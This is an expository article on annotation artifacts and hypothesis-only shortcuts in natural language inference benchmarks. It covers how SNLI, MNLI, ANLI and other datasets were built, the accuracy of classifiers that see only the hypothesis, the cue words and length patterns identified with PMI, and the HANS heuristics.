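# Hypothesis-only shortcuts in natural language inference benchmarks, and the use of a small classifier to flag easy items

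## What natural language inference benchmarks are and how they were written

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another. Each item pairs a premise, which the reader takes as true, with a hypothesis to judge against it. The usual labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction (the premise rules it out) and neutral (the premise leaves it open). An NLI benchmark is a fixed collection of labeled items, and researchers compare models by the share they label correctly. Many researchers call the task recognizing textual entailment (RTE). Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, notes that authors often treat the two names as synonyms, and prefers RTE.

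*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI benchmark, SNLI. The instructions for the people who wrote its hypotheses include a worked example whose premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, since dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because it could be true but we can't tell from the caption whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

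That last judgement assumes that "the pets" are the two dogs in the caption. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, and are neutral if they may describe different ones. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, only sweeping universal claims can contradict each other. If they always assume it, "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts a sentence reporting Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court. Bowman and colleagues avoided most of these problems by having both sentences describe the same photo.

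Entailment in these benchmarks is also looser than entailment in logic. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set out the first shared RTE task in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), and told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. In one of their examples, the text is about a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal at a Mexican airport. The hypothesis that the cardinal died in 1993 counts as true, even though he could in theory have survived until 1994.

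### Why the label should depend on both sentences

A label describes how a sentence relates to its caption, so the sentence about the couch has no label on its own. It would be an entailment after "Two dogs sit side by side on a sofa" and neutral after "Two dogs are waiting for their dinner."

The guidelines in NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), written for a later round of the RTE challenge, make this a rule. The text together with background knowledge must entail the hypothesis, and background knowledge alone must not. There is a probabilistic version too, which Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, credit to Glickman and colleagues. On this version a premise *p* entails a hypothesis *h* if and only if it makes *h* more likely:

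P(*h* is true | *p*) > P(*h* is true)

"Paris is the capital of France" fails the condition whatever the premise, since its probability has no room to rise.

Poliak and colleagues therefore argue that a system given only the hypothesis should score badly, because it cannot be doing inference in the intended sense. If it scores well, there are two possible explanations. The system may be using knowledge of the world, since a sentence that describes something absurd is likely to contradict almost any premise. They consider this defensible as language understanding, though a little outside the spirit of the task. Or the system may have learned statistical quirks in how people wrote the hypotheses, which have nothing to do with understanding. Either way, a high score is no longer good evidence that a model compared the two sentences, which is what the benchmark was built to test.

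### Three ways of making the data

Early collections were small. FraCaS, a test suite that linguists wrote by hand in the mid-1990s, has about 350 items. The RTE challenges, which began in 2005, provided fewer than a thousand examples each. For the first challenge, annotators collected pairs to suit seven applications, including question answering and machine translation, and marked each pair true or false. The *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) dates the three-way labels to 2008.

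Larger datasets needed cheaper production, and Poliak and colleagues sort ten of them by who supplies the hypothesis and who supplies the label. In what they call recast data, a program converts annotations from another task into premise-hypothesis pairs with minimal human work. One such dataset, of about 3,400 pairs, was made from a test of pronoun resolution. One of its premises is "People raise dogs because they are obedient." Replacing "they" with each candidate gives one hypothesis that follows (dogs are obedient) and one that does not (people are obedient). The recast datasets in their survey use two labels, entailed and not entailed.

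In judged data, a program pairs up the texts and people only label the pairs. SciTail has about 25,000 pairs, with assertions made from fourth-grade science questions and their answers. A program matches each assertion with sentences from science texts, and crowd workers judge whether each sentence entails the assertion. The same assertion can appear with several premises. SICK, which has about 10,000 pairs and three labels, is also judged data, with sentences generated by rules and pairs labeled by workers.

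In elicited data, a worker receives a premise and a label and writes a hypothesis to fit. Of the ten, only SNLI and its successor MultiNLI (MNLI) were written this way, but they are by far the largest. In judged data, the sentence exists before anyone decides on its label, whereas in elicited data the worker knows the label before writing, so people's habits for producing a false sentence quickly end up in the text.

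### SNLI and MNLI

The premises of SNLI are almost all captions from Flickr30k, a set of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photos. Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. These new captions, the hypotheses, averaged about eight words, compared with fourteen for the premises. The researchers warned workers on an FAQ page not to reuse one sentence for many prompts, which a few had done.

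Asking for an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for every caption keeps the labels balanced. It also makes the premise alone useless for guessing the label, so if one half of an SNLI item reveals the label, it must be the hypothesis.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept this procedure for MNLI but changed the premises. Photo captions describe visible scenes and have little to do with time, belief or possibility, so MNLI draws its premises from ten genres of written and spoken American English, including fiction, government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The 387 workers who wrote the hypotheses followed instructions adapted to each genre, which again asked for one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct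 and one that was definitely incorrect. In one subtle pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The label is neutral, though one of the four people who checked it chose entailment.

Both projects checked their labels by having four more workers label each development and test item. The label that at least three of the five people chose became the official, or gold, label. All five agreed on about 58% of the checked items in each benchmark, and about 2% had no majority and are left out of scoring. Relabelling can show whether a label is right but not whether the hypothesis alone gives it away, since a hypothesis can clearly contradict its premise and still be recognizable as a contradiction without the premise.

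### ANLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built Adversarial NLI, or ANLI, by asking people to write hypotheses that a model would label wrongly. Each writer received a passage and a target label, saw the model's response after every attempt, and kept trying until the model erred or the attempts ran out (five in the first round, ten later). Two other people then checked each successful item, and a third broke ties. There were three rounds, and before the second and third, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on data that included items from earlier rounds. The development and test sets contain only items that the model got wrong and the checkers confirmed. The training set also includes items that the model got right.

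| Benchmark | Premises | Training items | Development items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Photo captions | 550,152 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| MNLI | Ten genres of American English | 392,702 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| ANLI | Wikipedia passages, with news, fiction, speech and how-to texts added in round three | 162,865 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

The columns show the standard data splits. Researchers train a classifier on the training split, tune it on the development split, and score it on the test split, which they have kept out of training and tuning. In SNLI and MNLI, no premise appears in more than one split, and half of the MNLI development and test items (the "mismatched" half) come from five genres absent from training. This prevents a classifier from scoring well by memorizing answers. It does much less against shortcuts based on writing habits, because the same pool of workers wrote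 the hypotheses in every split, following the same instructions. To address this problem, Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the ANLI test set alone.

MNLI and ANLI are still in use. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on them and had two other language models write new hypotheses following MNLI's original instructions.

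### Scores, cues and shortcuts

With three equally common labels, blind guessing is right a third of the time, which is called chance. Real label counts are rarely quite equal, so a slightly better floor is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always answering with the most common label. Williams and colleagues put it at 34.3% for the SNLI test set and at 36.5% and 35.6% for the matched and mismatched halves of the MNLI test set, all close to chance. The gap can be much larger. In Add-one RTE, a judged dataset about adding or removing an adjective, Poliak and colleagues found that one of the two labels covers 85% of the test items, so a classifier with 80% accuracy would do worse than always answering with that label.

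For each item, most classifiers assign a probability to every label, and the probabilities add up to one. Given a hypothesis about sleeping dogs, a classifier might assign 0.08 to entailment, 0.22 to neutral and 0.70 to contradiction. It would then predict contradiction, the most probable label, with a confidence of 0.70. An output of 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34 would be barely distinguishable from a guess. People writing hypotheses for ANLI saw probabilities like these after each attempt, so they could see how close they were to making the model err.

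A cue is a surface feature of an item that goes with one label more often than with the others. The organisers of the first RTE challenge tried to keep word overlap from becoming a cue, but discovered afterwards that pairs with very high overlap were more often false than true. Several competing teams noticed this, and it affected the design or performance of their systems. A system takes a shortcut when it gets the label from cues without judging whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

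Unlike overlap, which requires both texts, the cues that matter most in SNLI and MNLI are in the hypothesis alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) named them annotation artifacts, meaning patterns that the writing task leaves in the hypotheses through the wording of the instructions and the routines workers fall into. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers copied phrases even from the example with the two dogs. An artifact does not make any single item wrong, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" does contradict the caption. The problem is that too many contradictions across the collection resemble one another, so a simple classifier without access to the premises labelled about two thirds of SNLI correctly.

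Some items in these benchmarks presumably require a comparison of the two sentences, while others can be answered from a word or two. There are several hundred thousand items, too many to sort by hand. A small text classifier takes little compute to train, and if it labels an item correctly and with high confidence from surface features alone, there is reason to suspect that the item doesn't require the comparison. Can such a classifier tell which items test inference?

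## How well a classifier does without seeing the premise

To test whether a benchmark's hypotheses contain clues to their labels, researchers usually delete the premise from every item in the training, development and test splits, train a text classifier on the remaining hypotheses and labels, and measure its accuracy on the test split. In the example with the running dogs, the classifier receives "The pets are sitting on a couch" with the label contradiction, and nothing about a field. A score well above the majority baseline means the hypotheses carry information about their labels.

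A similar result had appeared outside NLI, in the Story Cloze Test, where a system reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. Poliak and colleagues cite 2017 work in which a linear classifier reached the best score of the time without the story, using only the writing style of the endings. In his Stanford course slides, *Natural Language Inference*, Potts credits a student, Leonid Keselman, with finding in a 2016 course project that models do well on SNLI from the hypothesis alone. Three publications reported the same result in 2018.

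### SNLI and MNLI without their premises

Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used Naive Bayes, which is about as simple as text classifiers get. It ignores word order and picks the label *y* with the largest value of

P(*y*) × P(*x*₁ | *y*) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *y*)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the words of the hypothesis, P(*y*) is the share of training items with label *y*, and P(*x* | *y*) is how often the word *x* appears in hypotheses with that label. The three labels are almost equally common in SNLI, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the words. If "asleep" accounts for 30 of every 100,000 words in contradiction hypotheses and 3 of every 100,000 in entailment hypotheses, one occurrence multiplies the odds of contradiction over entailment by ten.

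This classifier labelled 63.3% of the SNLI test hypotheses correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. With almost 10,000 test items, the gap is too large to be due to chance (p = 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰²). Tsuchiya unusually takes "the label is determinable without the premise" as the null hypothesis and keeps it if the classifier beats the baseline. Most statisticians would instead take "no better than the baseline" as the null hypothesis and reject it, but the conclusion about SNLI is the same.

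Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% on SNLI with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that represents a sentence by its words and its pairs of neighboring words. Two other classifiers gave similar results. Poliak and colleagues took InferSent, a neural model that came close to the best SNLI scores of its day, and removed the half that reads the premise. The remaining network, a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), reads the hypothesis word by word in both directions and produces a list of numbers at each word. The model combines these lists into one for the whole sentence by keeping the largest number in each position, and a small network turns that list into a label. It scored 69.0%, less than six points above Naive Bayes, so most of the signal seems to be in which words occur.

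Hypothesis-only classifiers score lower on MNLI, but still well above the majority baseline. Gururangan and colleagues report that fastText scored 53.9% on the matched half of the test set and 52.3% on the mismatched half, against majority baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. Poliak and colleagues report only development scores for MNLI, because the test labels were accessible only through Kaggle, a competition site. Their BiLSTM scored 55.5% and 55.2%. Both classifiers do almost as well on the mismatched half, whose genres do not occur in training. They therefore learned cues that have little to do with a genre's subject matter, as one would expect if the cues come from habits that the workers carried from genre to genre.

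A hypothesis-only score is a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels, since a better classifier may find more. It also doesn't show whether a model given both sentences uses these cues or ignores them and compares the sentences. Tsuchiya trained two LSTM models on complete SNLI pairs and then, at test time only, replaced every word of every premise with the symbol for an unknown word. Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 54.1% for one model and from 81.4% to 48.6% for the other. Both figures are still far above the baseline, so both models had learned to get labels from hypotheses even though they had premises throughout training. The exact figures call for some caution, because a premise of only unknown words is unlike anything in the models' training data.

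### Ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues ran their BiLSTM on ten datasets, including the pronoun dataset (DPR), Add-one RTE (ADD-1), SPR, FN+, MPE and JOCI. SPR turns annotations about the participants in an event into sentences such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". FN+ replaces a word of the premise with a supposed paraphrase. In MPE, each premise is four captions of the same photo. For JOCI, workers rated how likely a hypothesis was on a five-point scale, and Poliak and colleagues converted the ratings into three labels.

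The table gives test-set accuracy in percent, except that the baseline and hypothesis-only figures for MNLI are for the development sets. The last column gives the best scores published as of 2018 for systems that used both sentences.

| Dataset | Protocol | Items | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Gain (points) | Best with both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 | 34.7 | 89.3 |
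| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 | 21.1 | 80.6 |
| MNLI, matched | Elicited | 425,000 (both halves) | 35.5 | 55.5 | 20.1 | 80.6 |
| MNLI, mismatched | Elicited | | 35.2 | 55.2 | 20.0 | 83.2 |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 6.5 | 77.3 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 | 5.4 | none |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 3.6 | 80.5 |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 | 84.6 |
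| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 | 56.3 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 | 92.2 |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 49.5 |

The classifier beat the majority baseline on six of the ten benchmarks. On SPR, it also beat the best published system that used the premises by six points. That system's score dated from the dataset's release, so the margin is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the result means that the premises had added nothing measurable to the accuracy reported on SPR.

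SPR is also the dataset where the classifier most plausibly relies on knowledge of the world. Many SPR hypotheses say that something was sentient during an event, and on these the classifier scored 94.4% against a baseline of 76.3%. It correctly accepted sentience for "Experts" and "Mr. Falls" and rejected it for "The campaign", but it failed on expressions like "Some" or "Each side", which don't reveal what kind of thing is meant. Campaigns are not sentient, so it is hard to call this a quirk of the data. Poliak and colleagues still want researchers to recognize such items so that they can pick out those that need the premise. The gain on FN+ is harder to defend, because they trace it partly to ungrammatical hypotheses, which are more often labelled not entailed.

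### What a score at the baseline means

On the bottom four datasets, the BiLSTM gave every item the most common label. Tsuchiya's Naive Bayes did almost the same on SICK, answering neutral for 4,919 of the 4,927 test items. These four datasets may still contain cues. They are the smallest in the table, and a few thousand training sentences may not be enough for a neural network to learn a weak pattern. DPR is the clearest case, because even the best published system with both sentences scored 49.5%, no better than chance. The models of 2018 couldn't learn to predict its labels, whether by inference or by shortcuts. In ADD-1, the majority baseline is so high that a cue could raise accuracy only slightly. For SICK, Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that features such as negation and word overlap predict the labels well.

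Accuracy is also less certain on a small test set. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a pilot dataset in two languages of Cameroon, has 114 items, so an accuracy measured on it has a margin of error of about nine points either way. With three balanced labels, a classifier would have to get about 47 of the 114 right, or 41%, before a standard one-sided test ruled out guessing. *CamSpokenNLI* rightly notes that two scores that do not differ significantly are not necessarily equivalent.

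### Whether the creation protocol explains the gain

Hypothesis-only shortcuts seem most likely to come from elicitation, where workers write hypotheses to fit a label. The classifier beats the majority baseline by a wide margin on both elicited datasets, and on SNLI it doubles the baseline's accuracy. Tsuchiya's comparison of SNLI with SICK also fits this explanation. Both datasets come from the same photo captions and have sentences of similar length, but rules rather than people produced the SICK sentences. Tsuchiya thinks this difference may have caused the bias in SNLI.

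Poliak and colleagues looked for such a pattern across all ten datasets and found no general trend. SPR, which no one wrote by hand, gains as much as MNLI. SNLI and MNLI share a protocol, but their gains differ by about 15 points, which Poliak and colleagues take as a sign that mixing genres may reduce the bias. Gains on the judged datasets range from zero to 6.5 points.

The gains are also hard to compare. SNLI has 66 points between its majority baseline and a perfect score, and ADD-1 has 15. As a share of that distance, the gain is largest on SPR, at 61%, compared with 53% on SNLI and about 31% on MNLI. The baseline can also change the gain within a single dataset. Poliak and colleagues report 66.56% accuracy on both the development and test sets of SciTail, but the gain is 16 points on the development set and 6.5 on the test set, because the more common label covers half of the development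 items and 60% of the test items. Protocol is also tied to size. The elicited datasets are the two largest, and Tsuchiya compares a dataset with about 549,000 training pairs to one with 4,500. Because the ten datasets differ in so many ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the protocol.

A more recent comparison removes at least the difference in size. In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) built a Hebrew benchmark, HEntailment, by recasting existing Hebrew datasets for question answering, summarization and paraphrase. They compared it with two benchmarks translated from English, one of which, HebNLI, is MNLI in Hebrew. Each classifier was trained on 1,900 hypotheses per label and tested on 708 items, with chance at 33.3% and a margin of 3.6 points. The classifiers were a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that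 give more weight to rare words, and a fine-tuned multilingual language model.

| Dataset | Word counts | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| HEntailment (recast) | 40.7 | 42.4 |
| LCHAIM (translated) | 43.5 | 46.6 |
| HebNLI (translated from MNLI) | 47.0 | 57.8 |

With equal training data, labels are easier to predict from the hypothesis alone in HebNLI, which descends from MNLI, than in HEntailment, so the cues survive translation into Hebrew. The choice of classifier also matters: the language model scored 11 points higher than word counts on HebNLI but barely higher on HEntailment. This comparison is the cleanest evidence for the protocol explanation, but it isn't proof. Keinan and Tsarfaty had already dropped six of their rules for making contradictions, including verb negation, because a hypothesis-only classifier could detect the results. That screening partly explains HEntailment's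 low score, and another recast dataset without it might score quite differently.

A benchmark can also be built to defeat a hypothesis-only classifier, whoever writes the sentences. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) pairs items that share a hypothesis but differ in premise and label. A classifier that doesn't see the premise has to give both items in a pair the same answer, so it can never get both right. The hypothesis-only model in that work scored 49.3%, against a majority baseline of 41.7%, and got both items right in none of the pairs. The model given both sentences scored 81.6% and got both items right in 63.5% of the pairs.

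### Hypotheses written by language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave four language models the original SNLI instructions to test whether the models would produce cleaner data than crowd workers, who have a reason to write quickly and repeat themselves. They collected hypotheses from each model for a third of the SNLI training premises and all of the development premises. After checking 300 pairs per model by hand, they dropped PaLM 2 because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI.

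They trained Naive Bayes and BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, on the hypotheses from one source at a time and tested each classifier on all sources. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent for Naive Bayes, then for BERT.

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral 7B | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (human) | 64 / 72 | 67 / 70 | 64 / 65 | 82 / 88 |
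| Llama 2 | 49 / 58 | 85 / 91 | 70 / 70 | 77 / 81 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 / 51 | 61 / 77 | 80 / 86 | 64 / 72 |
| GPT-4 | 51 / 65 | 69 / 73 | 69 / 68 | 92 / 96 |

All three models did worse than the crowd workers. GPT-4's hypotheses had the most reliable labels and were also the easiest to label without a premise, with 96% accuracy.

The strangest result is in the top right cell. Classifiers trained on human hypotheses did much better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new human ones, 88% against 72% for BERT. A BERT classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses got only 65% on SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that GPT-4's hypotheses may contain artifacts similar to SNLI's. Plausibly, GPT-4 uses some of the same tricks as the workers, but far more consistently. That would explain why a classifier trained on the full human variety recognizes them easily, while one trained only on GPT-4's narrower set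 misses much of what people do. Word-for-word copying doesn't explain the result, because GPT-4's hypotheses shared few words with the SNLI ones for the same premise and label.

These models are from 2023. In 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured hypothesis-only accuracy on MNLI and ANLI again, to compare with much newer models.

### Generated logic problems

Cues can appear even when a program writes the hypotheses. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, generate logic problems automatically, confirm every label with a solver, and turn the formulas into English with templates. A hypothesis-only classifier on TF-IDF features scored 0.48 on one version of this data, against chance of 0.33. The cause was a gap in the inference rules, which had no way to refute a universal statement such as "all A are B". A hypothesis of that form could be labelled entailment or neutral,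 but in effect not contradiction. After Juran and colleagues added two rules for refuting universal statements, the score on fresh problems fell to 0.39, which is still above chance, so some cue presumably remains.

They also looked at ProofWriter, an earlier generated dataset for reasoning from facts and rules in simple English. Among its test items, 96% of the contradictions have a negated hypothesis, compared with 7% of the entailments. Answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis has a negation, and "entailment" otherwise, is right for 94.5% of the items with those two labels.

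A cue like this can mislead researchers as well as models. Juran and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from problems in which nearly every step of the proof is unavoidable. At first it seemed to, with a gain of 0.11 on one outside test. They then noticed that negation was much more strongly associated with contradiction in this training set than in the comparison set. After they balanced the negations, the difference was no longer significant on any test.

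### Fact verification, and cues in the other text

Fact verification has almost the same structure as NLI. A system reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The claim corresponds to the hypothesis, so the equivalent of a hypothesis-only test is to hide the evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, cite a 2019 finding that claim-only classifiers could partly solve FEVER, a large benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia. They also ran a claim-only test on SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, by prompting the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Without usable evidence, the model almost always answered "not enough information", and they saw no sign that it could recover the other labels.

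That is weaker evidence than a trained classifier would have given. A model that never trained on the dataset's claims could not have learned how its writers worded true and false ones, and "not enough information" is the right response to a claim without evidence. The same problem applies to *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian culture. Two instruction-tuned Gemma models got F1 scores between 21 and 29 on it without the premises, and *SEA-NLI* counts this as robust because random guessing would give 33. But if F1 is an average over three equally common labels, a model that always answers neutral gets about 17, so a low score may only show that the models sensibly answered neutral. Training a classifier on the *SEA-NLI* hypotheses would test whether they contain cues.

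Qiu and colleagues found a much bigger problem in the evidence. Builders of such benchmarks need items with insufficient evidence, and one easy way to make them is to put a fixed "no evidence" marker where the evidence would be. Models trained on such items identified them perfectly, with an F1 of 1.000 for the "not enough information" label. When the evidence was instead a real passage, related to the claim but inconclusive, the F1 for that label was 0.000. This happened with three language models and five training runs of each. Qwen2.5-7B, which had handled related but inconclusive evidence fairly well when prompted (0.793), dropped to 0.054 after fine-tuning on the marker items. The models had learned to spot the marker. A claim-only classifier cannot detect this kind of cue because it never sees the evidence.

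## Which words and patterns give the label away

A hypothesis-only score shows that a benchmark's hypotheses contain cues, but not which ones. Researchers find the cues by counting how often each word occurs with each label.

### Scoring a word

Poliak and colleagues used a simple statistic, the share of a word's occurrences that come with a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

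In a benchmark with three equally common labels, a word that has nothing to do with the label scores about 0.33 for each. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by coincidence:

PMI(word, label) = log( p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) )

A PMI of zero means that the word and the label are independent. Since p(word, label) / p(word) equals p(label | word), PMI is the logarithm of p(label | word) / p(label). When the labels are equally common, PMI and p(label | word) therefore rank words in the same order.

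These measures also overrate rare words. A word that occurs once in the training set has a p(label | word) of 1 for whatever label it came with, so many words reach the top of a raw ranking by chance. Poliak and colleagues left out words with fewer than five occurrences, and *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) set the minimum at 50. Gururangan and colleagues instead added 100 to every word-label count before computing PMI (add-100 smoothing). The table shows the effect of this smoothing on three words with invented counts, using natural logarithms and equally common labels.

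| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Share in contradictions | PMI with contradiction | The same after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 400 | 600 | 9,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| asleep | 50 | 50 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| snoozing | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.03 |

Without smoothing, "snoozing" has the highest PMI with contradiction, even though it appears in only five sentences. Smoothing changes its counts for the three labels to a nearly even 100, 100 and 105, so its PMI falls almost to zero. "Asleep" and "no" are tied before smoothing, but "asleep" then keeps most of its score and "no" keeps nearly all of it. Smoothed PMI thus favors words that are both common and unevenly distributed across the labels.

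Scores based on small counts should be treated with caution. Poliak and colleagues give "instrument" a score of 0.90 for entailment, based on 20 occurrences. Liu and colleagues give it 0.74, based on at least 500 occurrences in the SNLI training set.

### The cues, label by label

Liu and colleagues looked for phrases as well as single words. The table lists some of their strongest cues. For each cue, it gives the percentage of training hypotheses containing the cue that have the label. An ellipsis stands for any one word.

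| Label | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "outdoors" (78.8), "instrument" (74.4), "in this picture" (96.4) | "Several" (54.7), "various" (53.7), "There is an" (68.8) |
| Neutral | "vacation" (91.0), "favorite" (88.7), "tall human" (99.7) | "also" (68.6), "They wanted to" (81.4), "because he was" (77.8) |
| Contradiction | "Nobody" (99.7), "cats" (93.4), "dog … sleeping" (97.5) | "never" (79.0), "There are no" (92.4), "does not … any" (91.9) |

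The easiest way to write a sentence that must be true is to say less than the premise. Workers seem to have replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument", "beach" with "outdoors", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". They also dropped gender, which makes "human" and "person" signs of entailment. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Its entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock."

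A neutral hypothesis has to add something the premise leaves open. For the same premise, the worker added a motive: the woman is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family". Purpose clauses are typical of neutral hypotheses, as are "because", adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", and superlatives such as "favorite" and "most". Poliak and colleagues' list also includes "mom", "owner", "birthday" and "competition". Photo captions seldom make clear how people are related or what the occasion is, so workers can easily invent these details.

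To write contradictions, many workers negated the premise. One wrote that a woman selling sticks "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Others described people doing nothing. Among the ten contradiction words that Poliak and colleagues list for SNLI, "Nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty" express absence. "Sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps" contradict almost any caption because the photos mostly show people doing things, and "naked" contradicts any description of clothing. "Cat" is probably on the list because many of the photos show dogs. Liu and colleagues also found that hypotheses containing "at home", "tv" or "in … bed" are contradictions about nine times in ten, probably because workers liked to move outdoor scenes indoors.

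Many of these patterns resemble the worked example with the two dogs, where the entailed sentence uses generic words and drops the number, the neutral one adds a purpose clause, and the contradiction has the pets sitting down. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers copied the example, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the example contains no negation and negation is one of the strongest cues. Negation is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and it is also a strong cue in MNLI, whose workers followed different instructions.

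Even the strongest cue words are rare. Of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI, the most common appears in only 3.2% of contradictions, and the figure for MNLI is 7.6%. A classifier that gets two thirds of SNLI right without the premises must therefore combine many cues. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier whose only features were the phrases they had extracted, and it came within three points of fastText on SNLI.

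Lists of giveaway words need a comparison, since the top words in any ranking will look suspicious. Poliak and colleagues provide one from MPE, on which their hypothesis-only classifier did no better than the majority baseline. The top MPE words include "an", "woman" and "sitting", and most of their scores are between 0.5 and 0.67, while all the listed SNLI words score above 0.8.

### Length and grammar

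Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments, so a classifier given only the length would beat chance. The tendency is weaker in MNLI, possibly because its genres are so varied.

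The difference in length fits the habits above, since motives and adjectives make a sentence longer, and a worker can produce an entailed sentence just by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues checked for such deletions by treating each sentence as an unordered collection of words. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. If the three labels are equally common, about 3% of all hypotheses are of this kind, and about 96% of those are entailments.

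In FN+, the cue for "not entailed" is bad grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations." Poliak and colleagues read 200 hypotheses and found that 88% of those their classifier correctly labelled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled not entailed. The classifier's mistakes followed the same pattern. Not-entailed hypotheses that it labelled entailed were grammatical more often (38%) than those it labelled correctly, and entailed hypotheses that it labelled not entailed were grammatical less often (68%).

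### Word overlap between the sentences

Neither a hypothesis-only classifier nor a PMI list compiled from one text at a time can detect whether the words of a hypothesis also occur in the premise. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, notes that PMI has this limit because a score for a single word in a single text can't express a cue that spans both texts.

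Overlap cues still turn up in new data. *SEA-NLI* measures overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. If a premise of ten different words and a hypothesis of five share four, their similarity is 4/11, or 0.36. The paper then tests a rule that predicts labels from overlap alone, assigning entailment to the highest values, contradiction to the middle ones and neutral to the lowest. This rule reached an F1 score of 57% on the unfiltered data and 40% on the hard subset, so filtering weakened the cue but did not quite remove it.

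High word overlap between premise and hypothesis can indicate different labels, depending on how people made the data. In SNLI and MNLI, unlike in the first RTE challenge, pairs with very high overlap are mostly entailments, so a model trained on them may learn to treat overlap as proof of entailment.

### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which tests whether models have learned three fallible heuristics.

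| Heuristic | What a model would assume | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

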